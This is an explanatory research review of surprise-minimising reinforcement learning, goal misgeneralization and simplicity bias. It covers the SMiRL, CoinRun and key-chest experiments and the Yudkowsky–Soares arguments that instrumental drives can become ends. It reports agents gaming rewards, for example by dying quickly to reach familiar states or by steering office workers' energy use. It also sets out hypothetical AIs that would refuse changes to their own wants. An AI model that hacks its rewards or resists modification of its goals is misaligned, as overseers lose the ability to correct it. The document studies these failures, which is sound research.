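The agent's actions affect its later rewards by changing both its state and the model. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outside in changeable weather and could build a shelter. The inside of the shelter is unfamiliar to the robot at first, but soon becomes its most familiar place.

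Suppose the robot has seen four kinds of weather twice each, and the weather continues to rotate through them. Its model adds one imaginary visit to each of the five possible states, so that the shelter doesn't start with a probability of zero. The first step inside then has a probability of 1/13 and a surprise of 3.70 bits, compared with 2.12 bits for another step outside. The next three steps inside have surprises of 2.81, 2.32 and 2.00 bits, and the surprise keeps falling after that, while each step outside stays at a little over 2 bits. After eight steps the total is 16.9 bits inside and 17.9 outside, but a robot that considered only its next reward would stay outside forever.

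To let the agent plan for this, Berseth and colleagues gave it the model's current parameters and the number of steps so far, along with the state. Otherwise the same state would earn different rewards at different times, for reasons the agent couldn't detect.

### Tetris, Doom, a haunted house and a cliff

The Tetris agents played on a board of 40 cells with pieces made of three squares. The model recorded how often each cell had been full. If a cell had been empty in nine boards out of ten, leaving it empty produced 0.15 bits of surprise and filling it produced 3.32, just as with the lizard's warmth. A growing pile fills cells that are usually empty, so the agent reduces surprise by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training it played without dying, matching an agent that Berseth and colleagues had penalised directly for dying. The estimated entropy of its boards was 5.2, compared with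 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for an agent trained to seek novelty.

In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agents learned to dodge enemies' fireballs without any reward for avoiding damage. The entropy of what they saw was about 7 lower than under random play in one scenario and 43 lower in the other.

Berseth and colleagues got these results only after blocking an easier solution. The Doom agents first learned to get killed as fast as possible, because dying returned them to a similar starting state, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. Tetris agents could likewise keep their boards similar by stacking pieces in one tower and losing quickly, so the researchers made the episode continue after a loss. Burda and colleagues' curious agents had avoided dying because it returned them to a familiar start, which is the same reason the Doom agents sought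 it. So a reward for low surprise doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to survive, although Friston's theory starts from organisms that do survive.

In the haunted house, enemies chased the agent around a map with a safe room on the far side. The doors to the room moved between episodes, so the agent had to search for them, and the search was surprising. An agent rewarded only for minimising surprise didn't explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to look for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. This resembles the sacrifice that would distinguish a preference from a habit, although the exploration bonus may have offset some of it during training.

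Berseth and colleagues also trained simulated humanoids in three tests. In one, the humanoid started out moving toward a cliff at a metre per second. In another, it stood on a treadmill moving backward at the same speed, and in the third, it balanced on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. Over 12 training runs, the reward for minimising surprise reduced falls in all three tests. The agents learned to brace against the ground at the cliff's edge and to jump forward on the treadmill. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many ways to fall. Because a fall could end the episode, the researchers repeated the tests with episodes of fixed length. The agents still fell less at the cliff and on the pedestal, but had trouble learning the treadmill test.

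Another experiment comes closest to turning a prior into a goal. Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris model with a picture of a board they wanted, such as a box or a checkerboard, as if the agent had already seen it. The agent then arranged its pieces to resemble the picture. The reward formula was the same as before, but the picture gave the agent a different aim.

### Why a quiet world teaches nothing

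An agent can earn this reward by standing still, without learning any skill, if nothing happens until it acts. Berseth and colleagues therefore distinguish stable environments from unstable ones by comparing the entropy of random play, play that minimises surprise and play that seeks novelty. In Tetris, an unstable environment, random play has nearly as much entropy as play that seeks novelty, and far more than play that minimises surprise. In the Atari game Berzerk, a stable one, minimising surprise lowered entropy only slightly, from 180.0 under random play to 177.1, while seeking novelty raised it to 197.2.

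Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is more like Tetris, because weather, decay and other agents keep disturbing it. That seems right, and it makes the reward both more useful and more worrying. An agent that dodges a fireball leaves its source in place, but it could also remove whatever keeps surprising it. Some of the Atari agents did this on a small scale. In Assault the agent hid on the left of the screen and became good at shooting ships, and in Carnival it reduced the number of moving objects.

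The agent's behaviour also depends on what it can observe. Berseth and colleagues note that including or leaving out a kind of observation changes what surprises the agent. Their agents couldn't switch off their own cameras. An agent that could do so could easily collect this reward by creating its own dark room, without putting the rest of the world in order.

### When the surprises are people

People are among the least predictable things in most environments, so an agent rewarded for low surprise may try to make them more regular. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) tried this in a simulated office. Each day, a controller set hourly energy prices for the workers, who moved their energy use to cheaper hours. The controller was rewarded mainly for reducing the building's energy bill, but it also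 got a small reward if the workers' use at each hour was close to its level on earlier days.

The workers' energy use became steadier from day to day, and the controller learned faster. It reached its best performance on the energy bill after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the surprise reward. The best weight for that reward was about 0.12. At 0.25 or above, the controller did worse than with no surprise reward, perhaps because it explored too little.

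The controller achieved this steadiness by shifting the workers' energy use to just before the expensive hours. This was cheap for the building and very predictable, but if many buildings did it at once, the spike in demand would strain the grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute the problem to a cost their simulation left out and suggest rewarding the controller for spreading demand more evenly. The workers were simple programs that reliably responded to prices. Real people might resent being steered, and the experiment can't show how a more capable controller would respond to that.

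### Being predictable to others

Later researchers have mostly used low surprise to help with some other task. *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization* (Suri, Shi and colleagues, 2020) adds a surprise-minimising term to the training of teams that fight in the video game StarCraft II, and reports that performance stayed stable across the scenarios.

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* rewards agents for a low entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state given the earlier ones. Suppose a robot guard walks the same loop through 16 rooms all night. It spends equal time in each room, so a model that records only how often it visits each one gives every visit a surprise of 4 bits. SMiRL would reward the guard for staying in a single room. But anyone who knows where the guard is can predict exactly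 where it will go next, so its entropy rate is already zero, and a reward for a low entropy rate would give it no reason to stop walking.

On a simulated highway, this reward made cars stop overtaking and slow down, from an average speed of 5.62 to 5.05 in the simulator's units. They earned less reward per step because the task rewarded faster driving, but their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9. At a roundabout, the same reward made cars keep up a high speed to get through as fast as possible, because most of the unpredictability came from the roundabout. A preference for predictability can make an agent either cautious or hasty, depending on where it expects surprises.

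### Taking the reward away

All these agents sought order because their training rewarded it, as Turner's account of reinforcement would predict. It is less clear what the trained agents are pursuing. In ordinary Tetris, the familiar boards are also the ones with few blocks, so training would strengthen a liking for low piles as much as a liking for familiar boards. To tell the two apart, someone could take an agent trained on ordinary games, stop its learning, and fill its model with memories of tall, regular piles. An agent that wanted familiar boards would start building towers, while one that just liked low piles would keep clearing rows. Berseth and colleagues' checkerboard experiment used similar false memories, but to teach by example.

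These experiments also do not test whether order-seeking would outlast its reward. Switching the reward off would prove little. A better test would continue training with a new reward unrelated to surprise, such as points for collecting coins in the haunted house, and make visiting the safe room a detour that meant collecting fewer coins. Most agents would probably stop visiting the room once training had penalised the detour often enough. If some kept making the detour much longer than a control group that had learned the same route for an ordinary reward, that would be evidence that they had come to want a predictable world for its own sake.

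## The case that useful habits of thought can become ends

An agent that kept making a detour to a safe room long after the detour had stopped helping it would have a want that no longer served its original purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could have many wants like this. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that cares about 200 different things, none of them humanlike, including symmetry, by some measure of its own, and code that uses memory elegantly. A liking for such code once helped the AI pursue another goal, so gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its results, built the liking in. The AI has since outgrown that goal, but it still wants the elegant code.

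Training can build in a liking for order if order is useful for long enough. This can happen even if nobody rewards order itself and the bias toward simple functions plays no part.

### How a means gets left behind

Suppose a company trains an AI to write programs and rewards it only when a program passes its tests on a machine with little memory. Early on, the AI can't predict how much memory a program will need. But programs that store less tend to pass, so training strengthens whatever makes the AI favour them. Then the company buys bigger machines. Saving memory no longer increases the reward, but if it doesn't reduce the reward either, nothing in the reward pushes training to remove the preference.

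A penalty on large weights could still gradually remove the preference. If each training step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, weights that no longer affect the reward shrink by half about every 6,900 steps. The preference is more likely to survive if training ends soon after the bigger machines arrive, or if saving memory still helps occasionally.

An agent trained on a maze game kept pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although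 half of them were no use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

The agent lost time on these detours, which suggests a real preference for keys. But it had never encountered more keys than it could use, and nothing shows that it understood the extra ones were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses similar mazes, helps explain why training hadn't corrected this preference. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would behave much like one that valued only chests. The two would behave differently in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where seven of the keys can't open anything.

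### When a drive is cheaper than working it out

Most useful habits never become wants. A coding AI might choose the smallest data type by reflex, without tending to look for other ways to save memory. To want memory-efficient code, it would have to represent memory efficiency as something to seek, for example by scoring its drafts partly on how little memory they use. Learning to score drafts this way would also have to be easier than working out each time whether saving memory would help.

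Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested when a drive is worth having. They wanted a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. The bird could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, none of its plans led to food and it had no idea which way to go. So Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently in its current situation. This reward was proportional to

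1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. An action it last took 2 steps ago scored 0.5, and one it last took 20 steps ago scored 0.95. They then searched for the mixture of the two rewards that led the bird to eat the most.

The extra reward gave the bird an urge to explore, which substituted for planning. This helped greatly when the bird could plan a few steps ahead, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning would have. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid, no extra reward could improve on a reward for worms alone.

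Good planning isn't always enough, though. In another experiment, there was no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan, but it couldn't see a worm until it reached it, and it didn't remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate far less than a bird that moved at random. The best mixture of rewards for eating and exploring gave exploring nearly seven times the weight of eating, and with it the bird ate about 12 times as much as the random one. A bird that remembered where it had looked ate even more, and it didn't need the reward for exploring.

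Sorg and colleagues also found a case where the best reward included something like a dislike of unpredictability. They put a dark room in the middle of the grid, with two positions that the bird's sensors couldn't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a heavy penalty for places where the model kept making mistakes and a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. With this reward, the bird walked around the room and ate more than six times as much. Because the penalty was for errors in the bird's model, ordinary bad luck, such as the one move in ten that failed, didn't deter it.

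The designers wanted only worms, but the best way to get them was to make the bird avoid what it couldn't model. This is probably the most direct evidence that a preference for the predictable can be worth giving to an agent as an end. However, Sorg and colleagues found the preference by searching over rewards; the bird didn't develop it while learning to find worms. Such a search is closer to evolution than to how anyone trains a network.

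### Calculating what information is worth

If drives make up for poor planning, a very capable AI might not need them. Soares argues this about curiosity in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. People use "curiosity" to mean a pleasure they value, the drive evolution gave them, and useful behaviour such as looking into surprises. An AI that achieves anything difficult will need the behaviour, but it won't necessarily value the pleasure.

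The behaviour could come from a calculation instead. The value of a piece of information is

(expected result of acting after learning it) − (expected result of acting without it).

Suppose a robot notices a discoloured patch of ground. It estimates a 2% chance that something worth 100 is buried there, and digging would cost 5. Digging straight away is worth 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3 on average, so the robot does better to walk on, which is worth 0. But it also has a scanner that would show for certain whether the object is there. If it scans first, it digs only when there is something to find, which gains it 95, so scanning is worth 0.02 × 95 = 1.9. The robot should scan if that costs less than 1.9, and it can work this out without being interested in the ground. If the buried object could be worth at most 4, no scan result would make the robot dig, so scanning would be worth nothing.

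Nobody can assign a probability to a discovery they haven't imagined, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could still decide what to investigate. Human curiosity has the same problem and deals with it by rough rules. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, but nobody wakes up wondering whether their hand is still attached to their wrist. An AI could notice that some kinds of oddity have often turned out to matter, and set aside time to investigate them. It might do this better than people, who for a long time were happy to explain lightning by saying that Thor was angry. Many students find the real explanation boring, although it is far more useful.

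An AI that valued information only in this way would study people only as long as what it learned could change what it did. This is another problem for Musk's hope that a curious AI would keep humanity around.

An AI might also produce a very orderly world without caring about order. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe without repeating any. Once further experiments were no longer worthwhile, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat the same thing until the end of time. People would find this unbearably dull, but the AI doesn't dislike repetition, so it has no reason to stop.

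In a reply to Soares's essay, one writer accepts that a superintelligence could use planning to decide to explore, but asks how an AI would become a superintelligence in the first place. The writer expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because these drives let an AI practise and improve without outside rewards. The bird experiments give this reply some support, since the drive was most useful to birds that could plan only a short way ahead.

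Another commenter thinks even AIs in training may not need curiosity. A fleet of robots that pool their experience could explore even if no single robot were curious. Each robot could act on a single theory until it succeeded or destroyed itself, which would look fanatical to an observer, and the shared network would learn from the result.

Even a superintelligence has limited computing power, so it will probably keep many rules of thumb. In his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge described human values as rules of this kind. He was mainly talking about cooperation. People who follow "Thou shalt not steal" don't have to work out each time whether they would get away with it, and he suggested that AIs clever enough to work it out might have no values in the usual sense. But following a rule to save effort is different from wanting what the rule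 recommends. For example, a commuter who takes the same road every day without thinking will usually take another if it closes.

### When an AI would keep a drive

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI that starts out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. Whether it does depends on how it judges the change.

Suppose an AI scores the future as

cubes + w × discoveries,

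where the cubes are made of titanium and w is how much it values a discovery for its own sake. If it keeps its curiosity, it will spend some of its time on useless puzzles and end up with 97 cubes and 10 discoveries. If it replaces curiosity with a calculation, it will end up with 100 cubes and 2 discoveries. It prefers the replacement when 100 + 2w is greater than 97 + 10w, which is true when w is below 0.375. If w is 0, curiosity is just an inefficient tool, and the AI will get rid of it. If w is 1, the AI scores 107 with curiosity and 102 without it, so it will protect its curiosity as it would anything else it wanted.

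Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to show that an AI wouldn't adopt human feelings. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes could correctly predict that, if it became able to feel happiness, it would enjoy it and never want to change back. It would still refuse the change, because happiness would use up resources and leave fewer cubes. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, however much they would love cubes afterwards. This seems right, but it also means that an AI that already wanted lean code for its own sake would refuse a pill that removed that want. The argument shows that AIs with different starting points won't all converge on curiosity, but not that an AI will lose a drive it already counts as an end. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some AIs may prefer to keep such drives.

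A drive can also influence an agent without counting in the score it uses to judge its plans. Someone who keeps checking their phone may wish they didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have an impulse to investigate and also approve of that impulse, and that the impulse and the approval depend on different machinery in the brain. An AI could have the impulse without the approval, and would then probably remove the impulse once it could.

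Learning where a drive came from may not change the drive. Another commenter on Soares's essay knows that the fear of death evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, but says that having a million children wouldn't make dying any more acceptable. An AI could likewise know exactly which training runs gave it a taste for symmetry and still want symmetry.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that even a small w can matter. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for opening a chest, which ends the game, and also values each pickup of a key at 1. If it can drop the key and pick it up again, it has a reason to put off opening the chest for as long as possible.

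### What people will pay to know

People seem to want some knowledge for its own sake. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave students trivia questions and asked how curious they were about each answer. In one experiment, the students had to spend a limited token or wait to see an answer, and they did so more often when they were more curious about it.

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, asked people to risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. Participants who hadn't eaten for a while watched magic tricks or looked at pictures of food, and then a wheel showed them their odds in a lottery. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret of the trick or get the food, and if they lost, they expected a shock. The more curious they were, the more likely they were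 to gamble. In two experiments, the researchers found no clear difference between how strongly curiosity and hunger influenced people's decisions to gamble, though food had the stronger influence when 61 other people did a similar task in a brain scanner. Curiosity didn't detectably distort people's estimates of the odds, so they seem to have known what they were risking.

In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) describe people's strong urge to find out how a rejected option would have turned out, even though the answer can bring regret.

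Human curiosity began as a means and became an end, but this seems to have happened through evolution rather than within each person's lifetime. Psychologists once suspected that animals learn to like exploring because it leads to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* why most psychologists gave up this idea. A reward that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal unless food keeps following it. Exploration keeps its appeal even when no food follows, and children start exploring too soon after birth to have learned that it is useful. The fading of learned rewards suggests that habits picked up within a lifetime often don't become ends, though some may, as when a miser who began saving for security comes to love the money itself.

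The evidence that people want order is more mixed. In 2004 the psychologists Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued that people find things beautiful when they are easy to process, which would help explain the appeal of symmetry and of familiar shapes. But people also get tired of things that are too easy. When Kang and colleagues fitted a curve to their students' ratings, they got

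curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P),

where P is how confident a student was of knowing the answer, and 0 is that student's average curiosity. With no idea of the answer (P = 0), curiosity was about half a standard deviation below average. At 50% confidence it was about half a standard deviation above, and at full confidence it was 0.88 below. So the students were least curious when they were certain. This fits Schmidhuber's account of curiosity better than it fits a simple taste for the predictable.

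The brain also seems to learn a great deal by predicting what it is about to see and correcting its mistakes. Yet nobody seems to care how accurate their visual cortex's predictions are, or to choose where to live in order to improve them. This is some evidence for Turner's view that a system can learn by a criterion without wanting to satisfy it. Curiosity is different because it affects what people do.

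### Where training resembles evolution

Langosco and colleagues suggest that AIs may end up with substitute goals for much the same reasons that people care more about food and love than about having descendants. A substitute can be simpler than the real goal, and it can give feedback more often. An animal finds out at once whether it has eaten, but it may take years to find out whether it has reproduced.

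Singh and colleagues simulated how evolution could turn a means into an end. Their agents lived in a grid with two boxes and could eat only at the step right after opening a closed box. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through an agent's life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions to see which led agents to eat the most. The best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating, so its agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived. Other reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

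In this simulation, the search first chooses a reward, and each agent then learns from it. Evolution needs a similar second stage because genes don't carry what one animal has learned to the next. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that a kitten has to play at hunting because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. But a company can copy a trained network into every robot cat it sells. Training can therefore store the skill itself, whereas evolution could only provide a drive to acquire it.

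The comparison with evolution works better for an AI that has to learn while doing its tasks. If every task puts it in an unfamiliar place, training can't store the answers in advance, but it can store a tendency to explore, or to keep things tidy so they are easier to find later. The weights then correspond to genes, and each task to a short lifetime. An AI that spends days working on unfamiliar software fits this description better than a chess program does.

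Training can also correct its mistakes much faster than evolution, because engineers can change an AI's tasks and resume training the next day, whereas human brains have had little time to adapt to modern science. But this removes only the drives that hurt performance during training. A craving for sugar did our ancestors little harm when sugar was scarce. Similarly, a taste for lean code might do almost no harm while an AI is writing small programs for a test, but a great deal once it has a data centre to devote to making code leaner.

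## Does simplicity bias reach what networks pursue?

An AI could develop a taste for lean code only if lean code had once helped it earn reward. Simplicity bias doesn't depend on reward, and networks have it before they learn anything. If the bias also affects what an AI wants, as Ngo's argument assumes, an AI could end up with a simple goal that nobody rewarded. Turner thinks a bias toward simple functions needn't become something the AI wants. Experiments can help here, because researchers have measured the bias in many networks and have trained agents on tasks where two different goals would earn the same reward.

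### The bias in an untrained network

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions get far more than their share of the settings. Take a single unit with two switches as inputs. It outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The other 11 each compute a different function, such as "1 only if both switches are on". Someone who picked a setting at random would get a unit that ignores its switches more than half the time.

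Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this kind of count for a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The network had seven on/off inputs and two layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw computed. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up roughly once in 89 draws. If that formula holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

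Theory predicts a ceiling of this shape. A function f should have a probability of at most

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the network. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling.

Training starts from random weights and is more likely to end at weights that compute simple functions, because these fill a much larger region than those that compute complex ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this explains the popular observation that solutions which work well on new data occupy a large volume of the possible weights.

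The simplicity bias is already present in a network that has seen no data, taken no actions and received no reward. Such a network can't want anything, so the bias isn't itself a preference. But it could influence which preferences training produces, just as it influences which functions a network learns.

For years nobody could change this bias much, so nobody could show conclusively that it, rather than some other property of networks, makes them good at handling new cases. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used networks with a type of unit that makes the bias weaker as the random starting weights get larger. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these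 at random did no better than chance on the test half. Networks with the strong bias did much better than those with the weak one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest function was about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Complex functions were still more likely as a group, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, there are 1,024 times as many 20-bit functions as 10-bit ones, but each is 1/1,024 as likely, so the two groups are equally likely. If each extra bit only divides the probability by 1.41 (the square root of 2), the 20-bit group is 32 times as likely as the 10-bit group. In the strongly biased network, the two effects nearly cancelled, so before training its function was about equally likely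 to have any level of complexity.

The same arithmetic might apply to goals. If every extra bit halves a goal's chances, as in the rule Carlsmith considered, the simplest goal is far more likely than any particular complicated one. But there are so many complicated goals that an AI could easily end up with one of them unless the training data ruled them out.

### Ignoring the better clue

Training can make the bias extreme. A network that has to tell swans from bears could use colour, which is simple but fails on polar bears, or shape, which is harder to compute but more reliable. Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial versions of this choice in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A single cut-off on the simplest clue separated the two classes. The other clues put the classes in five or seven alternating bands, so a network needed several cut-offs to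 use them.

To find out which clues a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled some of the clues among the examples. Shuffling the simple clue lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex clues didn't affect it, even when there were 249 complex clues and one simple one. In another dataset, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

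The researchers then made the simple clue unreliable, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy while every complex clue allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple clue and got about 95% of the test cases right. They scored 100% when the simple clue was missing, so they had enough examples to learn the complex ones.

The experiment shows that simplicity bias can override accuracy, but it gives no evidence that the finished network values simplicity. The networks ended up with a simpler but less accurate rule, which looks like a preference for simplicity rather than a tie-break between equally accurate rules. But no network compared the two clues and chose the worse one. Training led each network to the simple clue and never moved it away.

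More data should eventually weaken the bias, as it does in singular learning theory. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as writing a two-part message, which describes a rule and then describes the data using that rule. An ideal compressor switches to a more complex rule once that rule saves more bits on the data than it adds to the rule's description. On partly artificial data, the paper's networks moved from shortcuts to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor. The networks that stuck with the 95% clue never switched. Perhaps they needed more examples, or perhaps ordinary training sometimes falls short of the ideal.

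### Turning the bias up and down

The strength of the bias depends on how engineers build the network. Teney and colleagues measure a network's complexity by feeding it inputs along a straight line between two training examples and adding up the sizes of all the rises and falls in the output. Outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a total of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give 3.

They then used an automatic search to design the small function that each unit applies to its input. For classifying images, a search that started from the usual function ended up with something very close to what engineers already use. But when the network had to output a digit's value as a number, the search found much more irregular functions, and the networks that used them were more complex and more accurate. The same happened with some tables of data, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of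 the week, can completely change the right answer.

The best amount of bias also differs between tests of the same model. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They measured its bias by dividing its sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoother units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one version of the model, while a measure adapted from Teney and colleagues hardly changed. Models with a stronger bias coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image but were easier to fool with tiny deliberate changes.

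Reinforcement learning agents have the bias too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, designed a network for these agents. Before training, it computes simpler functions than a standard network does. On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, it scored about 550 points more on average. The design changed several things at once, so simplicity may not explain the whole gain. The tasks rewarded controlling a body, and the new network was better at that, so it's hard to see the result as a step toward wanting a simple world.

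Researchers still don't agree on what "simple" means for a network. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) says it is still hard to find a measure that applies to every kind of network, works on large trained models and can serve as a training target. The paper proposes measuring how far a network's function is from a straight line. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves that learners restricted to a simple class of models will do well on new data, but that there is no such proof for the simplicity of an individual model.

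The choice of measure matters because a function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. "Is an odd number of switches on?" is a very short question, but flipping any switch changes the answer, so it is as sensitive as a function can be. Networks have difficulty learning functions like this. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a study of such functions in which transformers, the networks behind today's language models, had a simplicity bias so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn. Ngo's argument is about short descriptions, so evidence that networks are biased toward functions with low sensitivity doesn't automatically support it.

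### Running past the coin

These experiments are all about functions, but in reinforcement learning the learned function can amount to pursuing a goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts on the left and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that just went right would earn as much as one that pursued the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding obstacles.

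The agent did pick up the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would, but this may not show any interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and suggests that its own standard agent's 3.63% advantage could come just from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn simple substitute goals like "go right." But the preference for going right was easy to overcome. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test.

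The two-part message helps explain why so few levels can matter so much. Suppose "get the coin" takes 500 more bits to describe than "go right", and each level where the two rules lead to different places adds 5 bits to the simpler rule's message. If 2% of levels are like this, the simpler rule's message gains an average of 0.1 bits per level on the longer rule's, and becomes the longer of the two after 5,000 levels. If no levels are like this, the simpler rule's message always stays shorter. Reinforcement learning doesn't minimise a message, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that simplicity influences goals most where the training data don't determine them.

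An agent can also learn the wrong goal even without a bias toward simplicity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this for a mouse that should find cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores, on average, at most 0.01 below the best. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this mouse, whether or not "go to the corner" is the simpler goal.

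The paper's remedy is to keep choosing mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. In theory this prevents the failure, but in experiments it only made it less common.

It's also unclear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal in any rich sense. One part chooses actions and another predicts future reward. The predicting part rated positions next to the wall at the end of the level highest, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent heading for the place where it expected the most reward would have stopped there or turned back. This looks more like a simple habit than a plan to get somewhere.

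Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or merely reacting to whatever is in front of it. They compare how surprising the agent's path would be under each assumption. On a small grid, paths they had generated to lead to the wrong place had a surprise of 14.1 under the goal assumption and 30 under the reactive one, and the method correctly recognised them as goal-directed. Paths that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69. However, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward without formally specifying how low.

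### The forest that came back

In another experiment, a simple rule did leave the world simpler. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees in a grid. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously, without ever starting over, in 256 copies of the grid at once.

At first the agent moved at random, and there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of the grids, and then went a long time with almost no reward. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained. By the end it rarely chopped unless there were at least seven trees, and most of the grids had between six and nine.

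The agent emptied the grids because it had learned to chop trees. Midway through the experiment, this could be mistaken for a preference for empty grids, which have a very short description. But the agent began sparing trees when a more complicated rule earned more reward, and an agent that wanted emptiness for its own sake would have had a reason to keep chopping. The simple rule could still do harm. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back in an empty grid, the agent cut them all down and never got the chance to learn to spare them.

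The same paper describes an agent that had to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into it. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem. "Collect shields and apples" is a simpler rule than "collect shields while there are monsters", and the agent's behaviour fell between the two.

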